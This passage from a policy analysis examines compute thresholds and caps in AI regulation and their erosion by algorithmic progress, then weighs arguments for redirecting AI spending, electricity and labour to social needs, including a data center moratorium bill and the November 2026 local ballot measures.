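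The draft treaty supports these limits with a limit on hardware. Owners could keep clusters of up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

The two caps differ so much partly because they have different aims. Aguirre's is a backstop against superintelligence. He concedes that a compute cap probably wouldn't prevent dangerous human-level systems unless it was quite low, and he would use liability and licensing to deal with those. Scher and his colleagues want to stop well short of human-level AI. To be cautious, they set their cap below the compute used to train the most advanced models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded it, including DeepSeek-V3.

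The draft treaty also bans research that would advance frontier AI or undermine the treaty's inspections. Its drafters call this controversial and "normally a bad idea," but they include it because algorithms could still improve under a limit on compute alone.

The treaty's technical director could exempt safety testing, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the director judged safe. An exempt project might be allowed to exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, and a smaller one might be presumed approved. But the United States and China could each veto the director's decisions, so a cancer project could lose its exemption in a dispute about something else.

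### Thresholds that only trigger duties

In the European Union, the developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, test for serious dangers and reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Passing this threshold creates only a presumption that the model is highly capable. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold.

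California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. They must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP for most models and 10^23 FLOP for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

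| Rule | Compute | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, unmonitored limit | 10^22 | Inspectors must approve the run |
| Draft treaty, existing models | 10^23 of further training | Prohibited |
| Draft treaty, new models | 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Biden's order, biology models (revoked) | 10^23 | Reporting |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Testing, security and incident reports |
| Aguirre, reporting | 10^25, or 10^18 per second | Reporting |
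| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Published reports and plans, incident reports |
| Aguirre, caps | 10^27, or 10^20 per second | Prohibited |

An imprecise measure does less damage in a law that imposes duties than in one that imposes a ban. If the European threshold is too low, some developers run unnecessary tests, whereas a cap that is too low would prevent them from building useful models.

### What better algorithms do to a fixed cap

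To estimate algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues wrote a model's capability as

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the training methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is the average for three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because Meta had trained several sizes in each family with the same recipe. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

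After two years at that rate, developers need only a thirty-sixth as much compute to train an equally capable model. A fixed cap of 10^25 FLOP would then allow a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP two years earlier. To hold capability steady, the cap would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The estimate is very uncertain because the three Llama families give different values of k. The plausible range runs from no gain to fiftyfold a year.

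| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a fixed cap of 10^25 allows after two years, in today's compute | Cap that would hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Threefold (an older estimate) | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Sixfold | 3.6 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| Fiftyfold | 2.5 × 10^28 | 4 × 10^21 |

Under the central estimate, capability would still rise by about 0.3 a year if training compute stopped growing, a little over half the recent pace. A fixed cap at the frontier would therefore be a slowdown, not a pause, by the definitions used here.

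Scher and his colleagues justified their proposed ban on research with the older estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in about four years. At a sixfold rate, the same drop would take a little over two and a half years. Someone with 16 H100s could then legally train such a model in a few weeks without telling anyone.

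Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, cut the compute needed by about a factor of seven when Google researchers introduced it in 2017. A regulator who lowered the cap on a fixed schedule would have no warning of a discovery like that.

### Whether the cap would reach medical models

A cap that falls with algorithmic progress would eventually prohibit training some models that have little to do with chatbots. The training runs of ESM3 (1.07 × 10^24 FLOP) and Evo 2 (about 2.2 × 10^24) would both be legal under a cap of 10^25. If the cap then fell sixfold each year, a run the size of Evo 2's would become illegal after about 10 months and one the size of ESM3's after about 15. After two years, the cap would be 2.8 × 10^23. ESM3's run would be almost four times that limit, and Evo 2's about eight times.

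Without an exemption, the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 would prohibit both from the first day, though ESM3 exceeds it by only 7%. AlphaFold 2 used so little training compute that a cap starting at 10^25 and falling sixfold a year would take about four and a half years to reach its level.

Under a cap on training, laboratories could keep using existing biology models, and biologists might learn to train equally good ones with less compute. But Ho and colleagues studied general-purpose models, and they warn that the rate of progress may differ between training runs of 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. Biology models may therefore not become more efficient fast enough to stay under a cap designed around chatbots.

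A compute cap set near the frontier needs no medical exemption for now, but one that was lowered as algorithms became more efficient would need an exemption within a year or two. An exemption based on purpose would have the same problem as a license for medical research only, because a developer could present a general model as a medical project.

An exemption based on training data would be easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether a data set contains DNA or English prose, and a model trained only on DNA can't write the code for a better chatbot. Models trained on both text and proteins, such as AMix-2, would still be hard to classify.

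Exempting all biology models would be careless, though. Biden's order set a lower compute threshold for them than for chatbots because some could help design pathogens. Aguirre would also give extra scrutiny to a narrow model with expert knowledge of viruses. A sensible exemption might cover protein and DNA models but not those trained on data from viruses that infect people. Regulators would then have to judge danger directly, which a compute cap was meant to avoid.

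### How much compute new algorithms have needed

A compute cap might also slow algorithmic progress, since researchers test many of their ideas by training models. Barnett (2025) looked for evidence of this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, which catalogs 36 innovations used to pretrain two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he estimated how much compute the original paper's experiments used and how fast the hardware was.

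All the experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. That is 250,000 times less than 10^25 and 250 times less than the amount at which the draft treaty's monitoring would begin. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Many of these made the same calculation run more efficiently, so researchers didn't have to train a whole model to show that the idea worked. Some of them still needed a lot of hardware. For example, ZeRO, a method of spreading a model's training across many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

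Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a cap. Limiting the compute for each innovation to the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them. Limiting researchers to eight H100 chips would have had a similar effect. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

This probably understates how much compute matters. Published papers leave out many failed experiments, and other researchers often have to retest a promising idea at a much larger scale before anyone builds a frontier model on it. Barnett also couldn't see the work inside closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to economize, and under a cap they would probably design experiments that use less compute.

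The past may be a poor guide. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical such innovation would need 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level might slow research. For now, Barnett's evidence supports pairing a compute cap with some other limit on research, as the draft treaty he helped write does.

### Most Claude models of 2026 were under 10^26

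Kaplan disclosed that some 2026 Claude models that advanced the frontier were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that a compute limit can go out of date quickly. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, though he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP was higher than the training compute of any existing model when he proposed it. Twenty-one months later, most new models from one of the leading developers used less than a tenth of that amount. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a run of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 would match what 10^27 FLOP could have achieved in March 2025. A government that had adopted the cap and never changed it would in effect have let the limit rise 23-fold.

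The disclosure also raises a problem for California's law, SB 53. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that a rule covering only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP can miss capable ones, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He added that relying on this figure had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

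On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) argued in *backslashN's Shortform* that if frontier models need fewer chips than people thought, someone could train one in a smaller, better-hidden data center. backslashN called this "really bad" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov, who writes there about the economics of AI hardware, replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require.

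Nesov guesses that some of the Claude Opus models use about 450 billion parameters for each token and were trained on roughly 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens. By the standard estimate, that comes to 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which fits the disclosure. He also guesses that the pretraining run Anthropic has postponed to January will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If he is right, Aguirre's cap would have had little effect on Anthropic before that run but would have blocked it.

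### Gains that come after pretraining

Post-training can make a model much more capable without any change to its pretraining. Pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, helps to separate the effects of the two stages because it doesn't reflect post-training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's data, lists three successive Claude Sonnet models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) that had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index that Anthropic uses.

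The gap is wider between two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which had the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. GPT-4.5 had a much better loss than either model but scored only 137.

Such methods seem to have sped up the whole field. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's own index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, driven by reasoning models like o1.

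The draft treaty's cap includes post-training and would allow up to 10^23 FLOP of it for existing models. Its drafters estimate that DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from it, took about 4 × 10^24 in total. These rough figures suggest that the extra training took several times the treaty's limit. European rules are looser. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

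Gains from inference are harder to limit with a training cap. A finished model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. A model of the size Nesov describes would use about 9 × 10^17 FLOP to reason through a million tokens on one hard problem. That computation wouldn't count toward a training cap, and it is only about one ten-millionth of a cap set at 10^25 FLOP. A company could get better results from a legally trained model by running thousands of copies on different parts of a problem.

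Aguirre's speed limit is meant for this situation, but it is set so high that it would stop only an enormous system. At 10^20 FLOP per second, the same model could in theory produce about 110 million tokens a second, more than what 30 million people could say aloud in that time. A much lower limit might interfere with ordinary chatbots that serve many customers from one cluster, unless the regulator counted each conversation separately.

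### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to miss the dangers governments care about. Better data, fine-tuning, teaching a small model with a large one, and extra computation when the model is in use can improve a model without a larger training run. She also saw little scientific justification for the numbers governments had picked.

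Hooker cited small models that outperform much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, did better than the previous year's Falcon model, which had 180 billion parameters to Llama's 8 billion. But Llama trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on about 3.5 trillion, so Llama used only about five times less compute despite having 22 times fewer parameters. The standard estimate is 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Such examples are therefore more damaging to rules based on a model's size than to rules based on FLOP. Even so, a fivefold gain in under a year is large enough to undermine a fixed threshold.

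The events of 2026 have mostly supported her. Developers of frontier models are still getting past a threshold through better methods, and one developer now asks for a lower threshold. Her critique is less damaging to the use of compute as a first filter, which Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended in a paper of the same year. They argued that regulators can use compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, but shouldn't use it alone to decide what developers must do. A cap that prohibits everything above it would use compute in the way they advised against.

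### Falling caps, research limits and capability tests

Hooker suggested thresholds that change as the field does, and an index that combines several measures of risk. Some laws and proposals already allow changes. The Commission can change the European threshold without putting the whole law through Parliament again. In California, a state department reviews the definitions in SB 53 each year, but only the legislature can change them. Under the draft treaty, the technical director could lower a cap immediately in an emergency, but the lower cap would expire after 30 days unless the United States and China agreed to keep it.

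Someone still has to choose the new threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes lowering it whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than its predecessors needed. This is a sensible way to follow algorithmic progress, but it depends on developers disclosing their compute, which most keep secret for competitive reasons. The threshold also can't be lowered until someone has already trained the more efficient model. And the lower the cap goes, the more chips inspectors have to watch and the more ordinary research they interrupt.

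OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss and go beyond each limit only when they can understand and monitor AI well enough. One advantage of limiting loss rather than FLOP is that the limit still applies if a better pretraining method reaches the same loss with half the compute.

Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but lists three drawbacks. Loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change the number by changing how they train or test. A limit might also push companies toward reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. oaoage notes that each company currently measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the figures.

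Limits on research target algorithmic progress, and they can be milder than the draft treaty's ban. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes restricting the share of a company's compute that goes to improving capabilities. In its example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, while serving customers takes 51%. Companies would log every job and the chip time it used. Dean and Larsen admit that a basic version of this accounting would be too easy to cheat, but they think stronger auditing could keep the error to around 6%. The proposal wouldn't limit the size of a single model, so a company could train a large medical model if it was willing to use its research allowance on it.

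The hard part is deciding what counts as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss real capabilities research. They treat activities that need little compute as negligible. Barnett's catalog gives some reason to doubt this, since a quarter of the innovations in it took almost no compute. However, a tight overall compute budget would reduce the number of ideas researchers could try, including the many failures that a catalog of successes leaves out.

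Capability tests address the danger most directly, and Scher and his colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by capability if anyone could predict it. Anthropic intends to track, among other things, a model's general ability, its skill at evading monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Tests can also miss dangers that nobody thought to look for.

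A regulator could use compute to decide which models to test. It could require outside testing of every general model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and of any smaller one that matched such a model's scores, then decide whether to ban a model based on the results. This would exempt most biology models and cover an efficient chatbot that a cap of 10^26 FLOP would miss. It would not stop a dangerous model before someone had trained it, which was the original reason for limiting compute.

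## Whether AI's money, power and labour should go to social needs

Compute caps are meant to make AI safer. Other critics would limit AI even if it were perfectly safe, because they think the money, electricity and labor it takes would do more good elsewhere. Theirs is an argument from opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the same resources. It has four premises:

1. AI development uses very large resources.
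2. Those resources have better uses, such as health care, housing and food.
3. Somebody could move them to those uses.
4. Limiting AI would in fact move them.

Critics usually support the first two with striking figures and say much less about the last two, where the argument is weakest.

### Who makes the argument

*AI First* (Yau, Haugen and colleagues, 2026), published by the Climate and Community Institute, a progressive American think tank, makes the fullest case for redirecting AI's resources to social needs. Yau and colleagues argue that the "AI race" is not a good use of resources and that the government should build clean energy, schools, libraries, social housing and public transit instead. They see the AI boom as proof that this is possible. Subsidies, low taxes and quick permits helped companies build enormous infrastructure in a few years, and they argue that a different government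 could do the same for housing. Their plan includes a national investment authority, higher taxes on corporations and the rich, and the closure of "excessive" private data centers. They concede that raising enough capital for social purposes is tremendously difficult.

An opinion piece in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, asks why the country is building "ruinous housing for super-computers" when it could build healthy housing for people. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (2026) says concern about data centers taking land while housing is scarce is legitimate, but cautions that focusing on the buildings may distract from the political and financial power of AI companies.

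Pope Leo XIV supports only part of the argument. *Pope Leo warns of ‘spiral of annihilation’* (Winfield and Santalucia, 2026) reports that in May he denounced investment in AI and high-tech weapons. In the same speech he criticized European governments for raising defense spending at the expense of education and health care, according to The Next Web's *Pope Leo XIV calls AI-directed warfare a “spiral of annihilation”* (2026). That speech was about military spending rather than consumer AI, but his encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), is more general. It recommends several principles for the age of AI, including the "universal destination of goods," the Catholic teaching that the earth's goods are meant for everyone. In August he added that AI could become a tool of "economic colonialism" and widen the gap between rich and poor nations, according to *Pope Leo XIV on AI’s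 new ‘form of domination’* (Gioino, 2026).

### The sums for 2026

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts five companies' planned capital spending for 2026 at up to $828 billion: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, gets $720 to $740 billion because he leaves out SpaceX and uses the companies' full ranges. Neither total is all AI spending, since Amazon also builds warehouses and SpaceX builds rockets.

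The five companies spend about as much in three weeks as Congress gave the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for fiscal 2026, which was $47.5 billion according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026). The NIH funds medical research and supports more than 300,000 researchers outside the agency.

Global health aid is harder to measure. The main donor governments gave $17.6 billion directly to other countries for health and population services in 2024, according to the OECD's *The latest 2026 ODA projections* (2026). The OECD expects this to fall by 29 to 46% by 2026, which would leave roughly $9.5 to $12.5 billion. Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025) gives a broader estimate of $39.1 billion in 2025, which includes aid through international bodies. Ending world hunger by 2030 would cost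 $93 billion a year, according to a UN estimate reported in UN News' *Ending world hunger costs less than 1% of military spending* (2025).

| Item | Amount for 2026 | Share of the companies' spending | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by five technology companies | Up to $828 billion | 100% | Private; a yearly outlay on assets that should earn a return for years |
| Ending hunger by 2030 | $93 billion | 11% | An estimated yearly cost, not an existing budget |
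| NIH budget | $47.5 billion | 6% | Public; a yearly flow with no financial return to the government |
| Direct health aid from the main donor governments | $9.5 to $12.5 billion | 1 to 2% | Public; a yearly flow with no financial return to the donors |

Such comparisons can mislead. The UN News headline compares one year's cost of ending hunger with ten years of military spending, a total of $21.9 trillion. The cost is less than 1% of that total, but about 4% of military spending in an average year.

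Comparing an investment with a gift is a subtler mistake. A company that spends $828 billion on data centers expects to get the money back with a profit, whereas a donor who funds food aid does not. If the data centers earned 10% a year after all costs, the owners could give away about $83 billion a year indefinitely, a little less than the hunger estimate. If the investments fail, the owners will have neither the profit nor the $828 billion, and the critics' case will look much stronger. Yau and colleagues expect something like this because AI revenue falls far short of what companies spend on AI.

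The needs are still real. The OECD projects that aid to fight malaria will be cut by 60% and aid to fight tuberculosis by 57%. The World Food Programme plans to help 91 million people in 2027 for just over $12 billion, or about $130 each. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, has estimated that its top charities save a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,500. At $5,000 per life, a billion dollars would save 200,000 lives, though the cost per life would rise as charities used up the cheapest opportunities. The last billion dollars of data center spending very probably does less good. This is much less certain for the whole $828 billion, because health and food programs couldn't absorb that much in a year and AI may bring large benefits of its own.

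### Where the money would go instead

If Microsoft stopped building data centers, its managers would still have a legal duty to its shareholders. They might invest in other software, buy competitors, pay dividends or buy back shares. Alphabet spent about $62 billion buying back shares in 2024, when its capital spending was much lower. Shareholders who received the cash would reinvest most of it.

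Shareholders would give some of the money away. Americans donate about 2% of their disposable income, and about 6% of all American giving goes to international causes. If shareholders received the full $828 billion and followed the same pattern, charities would get about $17 billion, of which about $1 billion would go to international causes.

Much of the money isn't the companies' own to redirect. Four of the five, all except Microsoft, had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, meaning that they spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. Some are borrowing or raising money to cover the difference. A lender who would finance a data center at 6% interest will not finance famine relief on the same terms, because famine relief produces no revenue to repay the loan.

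Taxation is the obvious way to move private money to public uses, and Yau and colleagues rely on it heavily. They write that Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet avoided $50 billion in federal taxes in 2025, slightly more than the NIH budget. Some of this tax is delayed rather than lost. A 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment at once, so a company that buys $10 billion of servers saves $2.1 billion in tax that year, at the 21% corporate rate. If the deduction were spread evenly over five years, the company would save $420 million a year, for the same total. But a company that keeps buying more servers every year can keep postponing the tax, which is in effect an interest-free loan from the government.

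Congress could end that deduction, or put a 5% levy on data center spending, without limiting the size of any model. The levy would raise about $41 billion on $828 billion of spending if the companies didn't cut back. A strict limit would raise nothing by itself and could reduce the profits that other taxes depend on. People who want AI companies to pay for clinics therefore have some reason to prefer a large, heavily taxed industry to a small one.

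### What happened when opponents stopped projects

Some evidence suggests that blocking AI projects doesn't by itself move money to social needs. Local opposition helped block or stall 48 data center projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to Yau and colleagues. The large companies' building budgets should have shrunk if that money had gone to social needs, but Fitzgerald's figures show that they grew. In January 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend at least $640 billion between them during the year, and by October the figure was at least $720 billion. Local bans can push projects elsewhere, so a national limit would have more effect on total spending, but it wouldn't determine how the savings were used.

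Governments have also cut social budgets for reasons unrelated to data centers. Total foreign aid fell by 23.1% in 2025. Health Policy Watch's *Record ODA Cuts* attributes most of the fall to five governments, while eight others gave more. The United Kingdom made the largest cut to health aid in 2026, according to Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026). The British government had announced in 2025 that it would cut aid to pay for defense.

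The Trump administration asked for only $27.9 billion for the NIH in fiscal 2026, but Congress refused to make the cut. Congress has also kept global health funding fairly steady, but the administration has left billions of it unspent, as Common Dreams' *Health Aid Cuts in Secret Trump Deals Will Inflict 'Preventable' Death, Disease* (2026) reports. *What $1.5 trillion for the Pentagon could fund instead* (Semler) makes the same kind of comparison with military spending. This comparison is stronger than one with Amazon's budget because Congress could spend the Pentagon's money on something else.

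Yau and colleagues counter that AI companies use their wealth to shape federal policy, including their own taxes and subsidies, so a smaller industry would leave the public with more control over its budget. This is plausible, and the concern about concentrated power in Schneier on Security supports it. The argument also supports rules on lobbying and campaign money, which would address the problem more directly than a limit on construction.

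### Electricity, memory chips and skilled workers

The argument is stronger for resources whose supply can't grow quickly. A new power plant or chip factory takes years to build, and in the meantime the electricity and chips AI companies buy are unavailable to others, an effect economists call crowding out.

Electricity is the best-documented case. Meta plans to fund seven gas plants, totaling 5.2 gigawatts, for one data center complex in Louisiana, on top of three that regulators had already approved, according to The New Republic's *Bombs and Porn Are Bad Reasons to Build More Data Centers*. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions to set the price it pays power plants to be available in future years. That price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year beginning June 2024 to $329 for the year beginning June 2026. PJM's independent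 market monitor attributed about $23 billion of the cost of three yearly auctions to data centers, including ones companies had yet to build. That averages about $115 per year for each of the region's 67 million people, some of it charged through businesses' bills.

Evidence from earlier years is more reassuring. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group found that from 2019 to 2024, average electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more. Wires and poles cost much the same however much power they carry, so higher sales spread that cost over more units. This effect lasts only while a region has spare capacity, and the PJM auctions suggest that some regions have run out.

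Memory chips are the clearest case of AI crowding out other uses. AI processors need a kind of memory that takes much more factory capacity to make than ordinary memory. Micron, one of three large manufacturers, announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory to consumers in order to supply data centers. Raspberry Pi, whose cheap computers many schools use, raised its prices that month and again in February 2026, blaming the cost of memory. A limit on data centers would probably make computers cheaper for schools and clinics within months, but the benefit would shrink as manufacturers opened the new factories they are building.

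The evidence on whether data centers take construction workers from other projects is mixed. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, estimated in January 2026 that the American industry needed 349,000 additional workers that year, which suggests that each electrician working on a data center leaves one fewer for other projects. But the group's surveys have also found that contractors with data center work have much longer order books than those without it, so many firms could have taken on other projects if customers had ordered them. High interest rates and zoning rules also hold back housing. Data centers especially need electricians and pipefitters, while houses need more carpenters and roofers.

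AI companies may be drawing researchers away from work on social needs, but the effect is hard to measure. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Some of them might otherwise have worked on disease. But universities and medical laboratories would need money to hire them, and the NIH's budget, adjusted for inflation, is still 10.3% below its 2003 peak.

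Borrowing may have a similar effect. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the technology companies' growing debt could make capital more expensive for other businesses. This would affect affordable housing quickly, because developers borrow most of the cost. If the interest rate on a $20 million loan for an apartment building rises by half a percentage point, the tenants or the taxpayer must cover an extra $100,000 a year. Tomic was describing a risk and did not estimate how much the debt had already raised borrowing costs.

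A limit on AI would therefore help most directly with electricity bills and the price of computers. It would do much less for housing, and almost nothing for people who need food or malaria drugs.

### What AI companies and their foundations give

AI companies can reply that their spending already serves social needs, both through what AI does and through what they give away. The larger claim, that AI will cure diseases and make everyone richer, is a reason not to delay AI, but it is harder to check than the gifts.

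OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has made the largest commitment, promising $25 billion for health and for protection against AI's risks. It received about 26% of the company in October 2025, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and said in March 2026 that it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. OpenAI and the Gates Foundation are also putting $50 million into AI tools for 1,000 clinics in Africa. Amodei wrote in his January essay that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Microsoft promised in 2025 to give schools, colleges and nonprofits $4 billion over five years, partly in its own software and cloud services.

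These sums are large for philanthropy but small for the industry. Microsoft's promise is worth $800 million a year, about 0.5% of its capital spending. If the OpenAI Foundation's first $1 billion went to the patients losing direct health aid, it would replace between an eighth and a fifth of the $5 to $8 billion that donor governments are cutting. But the foundation's health program is mainly for research.

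The biggest pledges consist of shares in AI companies, so their value depends on the industry's success. A limit that halved OpenAI's value would also halve the value of the foundation's stake. This complicates the case for limiting AI in order to fund medicine. But it is a poor reason for the public to leave the industry alone, because the foundation's directors, not voters, decide which causes to support.

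### The data center moratorium bill

No bill in Congress would take money from AI and give it to clinics. The closest is the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers. Before construction could resume, Congress would have to pass laws ensuring that the wealth AI companies generate "is shared with the people of the United States" and that policies are in place to prevent job losses from AI. Each data center built afterward would have to meet further conditions in the U.S. Senate text:

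- It doesn't raise consumers' electricity or other utility bills.
- It doesn't worsen climate change or harm the environment.
- The communities it affects have the power to approve or reject it.
- No government subsidizes it.
- It creates union jobs with strong labor standards.

The demand to share the wealth is closest to the opportunity-cost argument, but the bill doesn't specify how much companies should share or how the government should use it. Some of the other conditions would be hard to meet. For example, almost any large building adds to emissions, so a strict reading of the climate condition would make the moratorium permanent.

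The sponsors mostly give other reasons. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), Sanders objects to letting a handful of billionaires reshape the economy and democracy, while Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez cites government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and rising electric bills. According to the announcement, the bill would give democracy "a chance to catch up." It would also require quarterly public reports on each AI data center's finances, water, energy, emissions, noise and jobs. Those reports would help settle several of the disputes about crowding out, and Congress could require them without stopping construction.

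The bill has little prospect of passing in its present form. When Sanders introduced it, an Associated Press story published by WRTV, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reports that she introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors, all Democrats. Both versions will expire when the current Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them, this time with Democratic majorities.

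### The November ballot measures

Local voters have gone further than Congress. On November 3, the side favoring limits on data center development won on 40 of 41 local measures, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026), written for Ballotpedia, an election reference site. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers.

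Other outlets give different figures for mostly the same votes. CNBC also counted 41, in 10 states, but described them all as restrictions on construction, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Only 28 of them proposed limits or expressed opposition, and 27 of those passed. The other 13 supported data centers in some way, and voters defeated them all. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, writes that voters in the midterms helped pass 46 of 47 restrictive measures. Those figures match Bonatesta's only if they include six votes held earlier in 2026, and they count the defeated proposals supporting data centers as restrictions that passed.

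Mahoney (2026) writes "nearly 40" in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* and links to Redbud Consulting's tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Redbud includes a measure only when the question itself is about data centers. Some measures, including Harwood's, also cover other large developments, which might explain a slightly lower count.

The measures were also milder than "bans" suggests. Five were full bans, and 12 were partial bans with narrow exceptions, such as for small data centers. Three towns in Maine adopted six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 40 results were advisory. Others required a further public vote on a large project, kept land zoned for housing (Wilmington, Ohio), or made developers who want tax breaks provide financial guarantees to the community (Perry, Ohio). Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how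 data center measures fared across 10 states*), so the results reflect opinion in Ohio more than in the country as a whole. But national polling points the same way. Giella cites a Gallup finding that 70% of Americans oppose AI data centers in their area.

Few of these voters seem to have been thinking about the NIH. Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity, land and noise. Mahoney quotes Jamil Davis, who organizes for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida and heard about utility bills and data centers at almost every door. Davis and other organizers also argue that companies choose poor and mostly Black communities for these sites. These complaints are about who bears the burdens and who gets the benefits. A town can act on them by refusing a permit, but it can't redirect Amazon's budget to hospitals.

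### Jobs and tax revenue

The industry tells local opponents that data centers bring work and pay for public services. In a study for the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, the accounting firm PwC estimated that data centers supported 4.7 million American jobs in 2023. Most of those jobs were at suppliers or in shops and other businesses where employees spend their wages, and many of the workers would otherwise have found other jobs. Virginia's legislative auditors, who had no stake in the answer, reported in 2024 that a typical data center employs about 1,500 people at the peak of construction but only about 50 once it is running. Schneier on Security is right that 50 is very few for a site that uses so much land and power.

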